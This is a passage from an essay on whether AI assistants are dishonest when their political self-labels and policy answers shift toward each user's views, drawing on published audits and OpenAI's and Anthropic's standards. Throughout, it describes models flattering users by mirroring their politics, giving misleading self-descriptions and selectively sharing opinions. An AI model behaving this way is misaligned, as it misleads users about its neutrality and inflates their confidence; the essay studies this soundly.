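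A bigger problem is that "I'm a little right of centre" leaves out the words "with you". When a person says it, we take her to mean that she would say much the same to anyone. A candidate who called himself a conservative in one town and a progressive in the next couldn't defend himself by saying he really does agree with whichever crowd he is facing. Users also tend to ask about an assistant's politics to decide how far to trust its answers, so they need to know whether someone else would have got different ones. The defence therefore works when the assistant includes "with you", but I don't think it works for the label alone.

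That is a claim about how people read a sentence, so it could be wrong. Researchers could test it by showing people the bare label and asking what they expect the assistant to tell a supporter of the other party. If most people expect the same reply, the label misleads them.

### Falsehood, misleading implication and intent

A user who says "It lied to me" may mean that the assistant said something false, that it said something true but left a false impression, or that it was trying to deceive. Each accusation needs different evidence.

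Falsehood is the easiest thing to show, and a researcher can do it by comparing a model's description of its politics with its answers to policy questions. The researcher first has to decide whether the description covers the model's answers to one user or to everyone, because it can be true of one set of answers and false of the other.

Whether a self-description carries a misleading implication depends on what listeners come to believe. Establishing this requires a survey of the kind just described, because model transcripts can't show what listeners believe, however many are collected.

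A false statement that fools a listener shows deceptive intent only if the speaker was aiming to create the false belief. Timoneda's experiment can't show such an aim, and neither can any other study that only compares replies. A model that learned from human ratings to say agreeable things might call itself right of centre without internally representing that the label was wrong. That would be closer to indifference to the truth than to lying. A model that was role-playing would also produce the same words without aiming to deceive anyone.

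Better evidence might come from the reasoning that some models write before they reply. A line such as "this user is a conservative, so I'll say I lean right, although I don't" would be strong evidence of dishonesty. But OpenAI (2025) says in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, that its models' reasoning is hidden from users and developers except, potentially, in summary. Outside researchers therefore can't easily look for such a line. Failing to find one also wouldn't show that the model was honest, since its written reasoning may leave out what produced the reply.

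The conservative ends up with the same false belief whether the model lacks accurate information about its own lean or has learned to please users. But to fix the problem, developers would need to give the model better information in the first case and train it differently in the second.

### A constant denial with shifting answers

An assistant might tell every user that it has no political opinions while its policy answers shift toward each user's views. The conservative's argument doesn't apply in this case, because the self-description never changes. The denial might even be true. If it means that the assistant's answers have no fixed political direction, the shift toward each user's views is evidence for it.

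It is still misleading, because most people would take "I have no political opinions" to mean that the answers are neutral. The conservative thinks he has consulted a neutral source, so he gives its agreement more weight than he would give a fellow Republican's.

DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to this in Timoneda's abortion conversations. Their replies moved toward the user's views as he explained them, but they usually refused to answer the direct question that followed. For DeepSeek, each step toward the liberal end of the user scale moved the reply by 0.35 points after the user's first statement and by 1.08 points after his last. For Mistral, the figure rose from 0.31 to 1.02. The examples are imperfect because some of the refusals didn't deny having views.

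Developers have a reason to prefer this kind of assistant. Timoneda points out that reporters can quote a partisan answer as the company's position, and that an agreeable answer can look like manipulation once users notice that others got a different one. A refusal avoids both problems, though it is less helpful. Giving every user the same denial also makes it hard to expose as false. If the conservative and the progressive asked only where the assistant stood politically, they would get identical replies, and would have to compare its answers on policy to discover the difference.

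### A self-placement that tracks the answers exactly

Now suppose the assistant's answers really are a little right of centre for the conservative and left of centre for the progressive, and it tells each of them so. Each label accurately describes the answers that user has read, so the slope is 1 and every gap is zero.

What the label leaves out is why the answers lean that way, and this affects how much the assistant's agreement is worth. Say the conservative is unsure whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs, and puts the odds at 1 to 1. The assistant tells him that it would. He should multiply his odds by

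P(it says so, if the claim is true) / P(it says so, if the claim is false)

If the assistant would have said so to any conservative, whatever the facts, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and his odds shouldn't change. If he treats the assistant as an independent source and uses a ratio of 3, he ends up at 3 to 1, or 75% confident, even though he has learned nothing about wages.

The accurate label helps a little, because it warns him that the source shares his politics. A label that stayed the same for every user wouldn't necessarily be more honest, and it could do more harm. If the assistant told everyone "I lean left" and then agreed with him about the minimum wage, he would take the agreement as a concession from the other side. He might use a likelihood ratio of 5 and end up 83% confident.

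When an assistant's political label for itself changes to match the answers it gives each user, the label accurately describes the conversation but misleads the user about the system. Adding "with you" to the label would remove most of the problem, because it would prompt the user to wonder what the assistant says to other people.

### An opinion shared only with those who hold it

In the remaining case, an assistant has a settled opinion but states it only to users who already agree. For example, it tells a progressive user "I think abortion should be legal" and tells a conservative user that it would rather not say.

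Gemma's answers on climate change roughly fit this pattern, since it affirmed the scientific consensus much less often to sceptics than to everyone else. However, these answers were mostly statements of fact, not self-reports. Claude's behaviour on abortion isn't an example, because it stated a view mainly to strong conservatives and didn't simply agree with them.

The assistant has said nothing false to anyone. People do this all the time, and we usually call it tact. The progressive has also learned something true about the assistant, since it steadily holds the opinion she heard, at least in the behavioural sense. But she may give that opinion too much weight if she doesn't realise that the assistant would never have told her it disagreed.

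The conservative would have grounds for complaint if the assistant had denied having a view instead of declining to share it.

He might also object that the assistant treats him differently because of his politics, which is a complaint about fairness more than honesty. Timoneda modelled his experiment on studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in whether the name suggests a Black or a white candidate. A rejected applicant can't tell that someone with another name got an interview. Similarly, a user who gets a refusal can't tell that the assistant answered someone with different politics, so a researcher has to play both users to find the difference.

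### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards for political conversations. An assistant that announces a political side usually violates either company's standards, even if it names the same side to every user.

In its report on political bias, OpenAI counts "personal political expression" as one of five kinds of bias. It means presenting political opinions as the model's own instead of as views that other people hold, so "I think abortion should be legal" would count as bias even if the model said it to every user. The definition makes no exception for users who ask for the model's opinion, although the definition of unequal coverage does exempt replies to users who requested one side of an argument. OpenAI also counts declining a political question without a valid reason as bias, so a model can't simply refuse to answer.

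OpenAI doesn't say how this applies to a model's description of its own lean. "My answers tend to lean left" describes the output and expresses no opinion on any issue, so the definition doesn't seem to cover it. "I'm a little right of centre" comes closer to fitting the definition, because it presents a political outlook as the model's own.

The report also says that a model's objectivity shouldn't vary with the slant of the prompt. The model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts must stay neutral. OpenAI measured the largest departures from this standard on strongly charged liberal prompts. It estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics. A grader that scores responses individually could also miss two mild self-placements that contradict each other.

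Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions on Anthropic's own platforms. It also quotes some of the first-person character traits that Anthropic has used in training since early 2024. In one, Claude is generally happy to offer opinions but discusses subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides", because offering an opinion there isn't its place. Claude can follow this trait by withholding opinions on those subjects. If it said "I have no political views", it would be claiming more than the trait requires.

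Another trait is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. An assistant that tells conservatives it is right of centre would fail this standard even if the label were accurate. So would an assistant that truthfully tells everyone its answers lean left, though Anthropic may not intend that result, since it calls the traits experimental and revises them regularly.

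Timoneda observes that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. He is right about the post, which describes fairness between viewpoints and has no separate rule for what Claude has inferred about the user. He doesn't make the same claim about Claude's constitution, which contains Anthropic's wider rules for the model, so his observation doesn't show that Anthropic has no such rule.

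The Model Spec's general rules arguably answer the question even without a specific rule. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. The lowest level is guidelines, which a conversation can override implicitly through "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Defaults at the next level up, the user level, can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. OpenAI also says that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalisation should never override anything above a guideline.

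A remark such as "I'm a conservative" is a contextual cue, so it could change the model's tone but not a user-level default. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in an earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025, which puts both "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" at the user level. If they are still at that level, a user's politics don't permit the model to misdescribe its own. The user would have to ask for that, for instance by telling the model to play a Republican, and then the description wouldn't deceive anyone.

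Timoneda checked the document's 18 December 2025 version. OpenAI updated it again on 18 August 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The update added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a user writes "You're obviously biased to the left, aren't you?" The notes list no new rule about users' politics.

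These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully follow the document, and Anthropic says that the instructions it gives Claude are not foolproof. Timoneda also used Claude through Anthropic's API, where customers don't have to follow the standards Anthropic sets for its own platforms. Claude's uneven willingness to discuss abortion is at odds with the aims of its training, but it doesn't show that the consumer product breaks its published rules.

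Neither company's published test would reliably catch a self-description that changed with the asker. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposing sides, and checked whether the model engaged equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, yet its answers shifted to the right for Törnberg and Schimmel's conservative asker. Both results can be true because Anthropic's pairs mainly varied what the user asked for. The method would be easy to adapt by having a declared conservative and a declared progressive both ask "Where do you stand politically?" and comparing the replies.

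### A self-report that would be accurate

An accurate self-report from an assistant that accommodates its users has to mention the accommodation. To the conservative, it might say:

> "When I know nothing about the person asking, my answers on policy usually lean left. They also tend to move toward the views of the person I'm talking to. You've told me you're a conservative, so you may be getting answers further to the right than a progressive would."

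This version gives the model's default lean, the fact that its answers depend on who is asking, and the direction in which they have probably shifted for this user. The progressive would get the same first two sentences and a different third one, and the two replies would not contradict each other.

A developer could measure the shift and put the result in the model's instructions, so the statement doesn't have to come from the model's self-knowledge. Otherwise the model could be guessing, because models are poor at working out what they would have said without a given piece of information. Timoneda proposes that developers publish the relevant figures for each release: how many users get an answer, how much users' politics affect whether they get one and which position the model gives, and what a user can infer from a refusal.

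Supplied figures would go out of date, though, and might not fit the topic. Grok's behaviour on abortion changed between two releases, and DeepSeek refused far less often on Catalan independence than on abortion. A blanket warning would also be wrong for many people. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's memory changed answers about the election so little that telling users "you may be getting answers further to the right" would have alarmed most of them needlessly. Suspicious users might even welcome the warning, and an assistant could then learn to give it because it pleases them. The wording should therefore depend on what the developer has measured, not on how suspicious the user sounds.

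Another objection is that the statement can reveal a guess about the user. The conservative in the example had declared his politics, but many users give only indirect cues. If an assistant tells such a user "you seem to be a conservative", the guess may be wrong, and the user may find it intrusive even if it is right. Leaving out the final sentence avoids this. The user still learns that the answers tend to move toward the asker's views, and he knows his own views better than the assistant does.

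Some people will also find the reply evasive, because they asked where the assistant stands and got three sentences about measurement. A shorter version would be "Left of centre by default, but I tend to shift toward the views of whoever I'm talking to." This is less precise but still much more informative than either label alone.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that a developer might leave the accommodation in place because the assistant now admits to it, and the conservative would still get slanted answers. OpenAI's own standard is that a model's reasoning and coverage should stay the same whatever the slant of the prompt. If a developer also kept them the same whatever the user's politics, "my answers lean slightly left" could be true for every user, and the assistant could leave out the admission that its answers shift.
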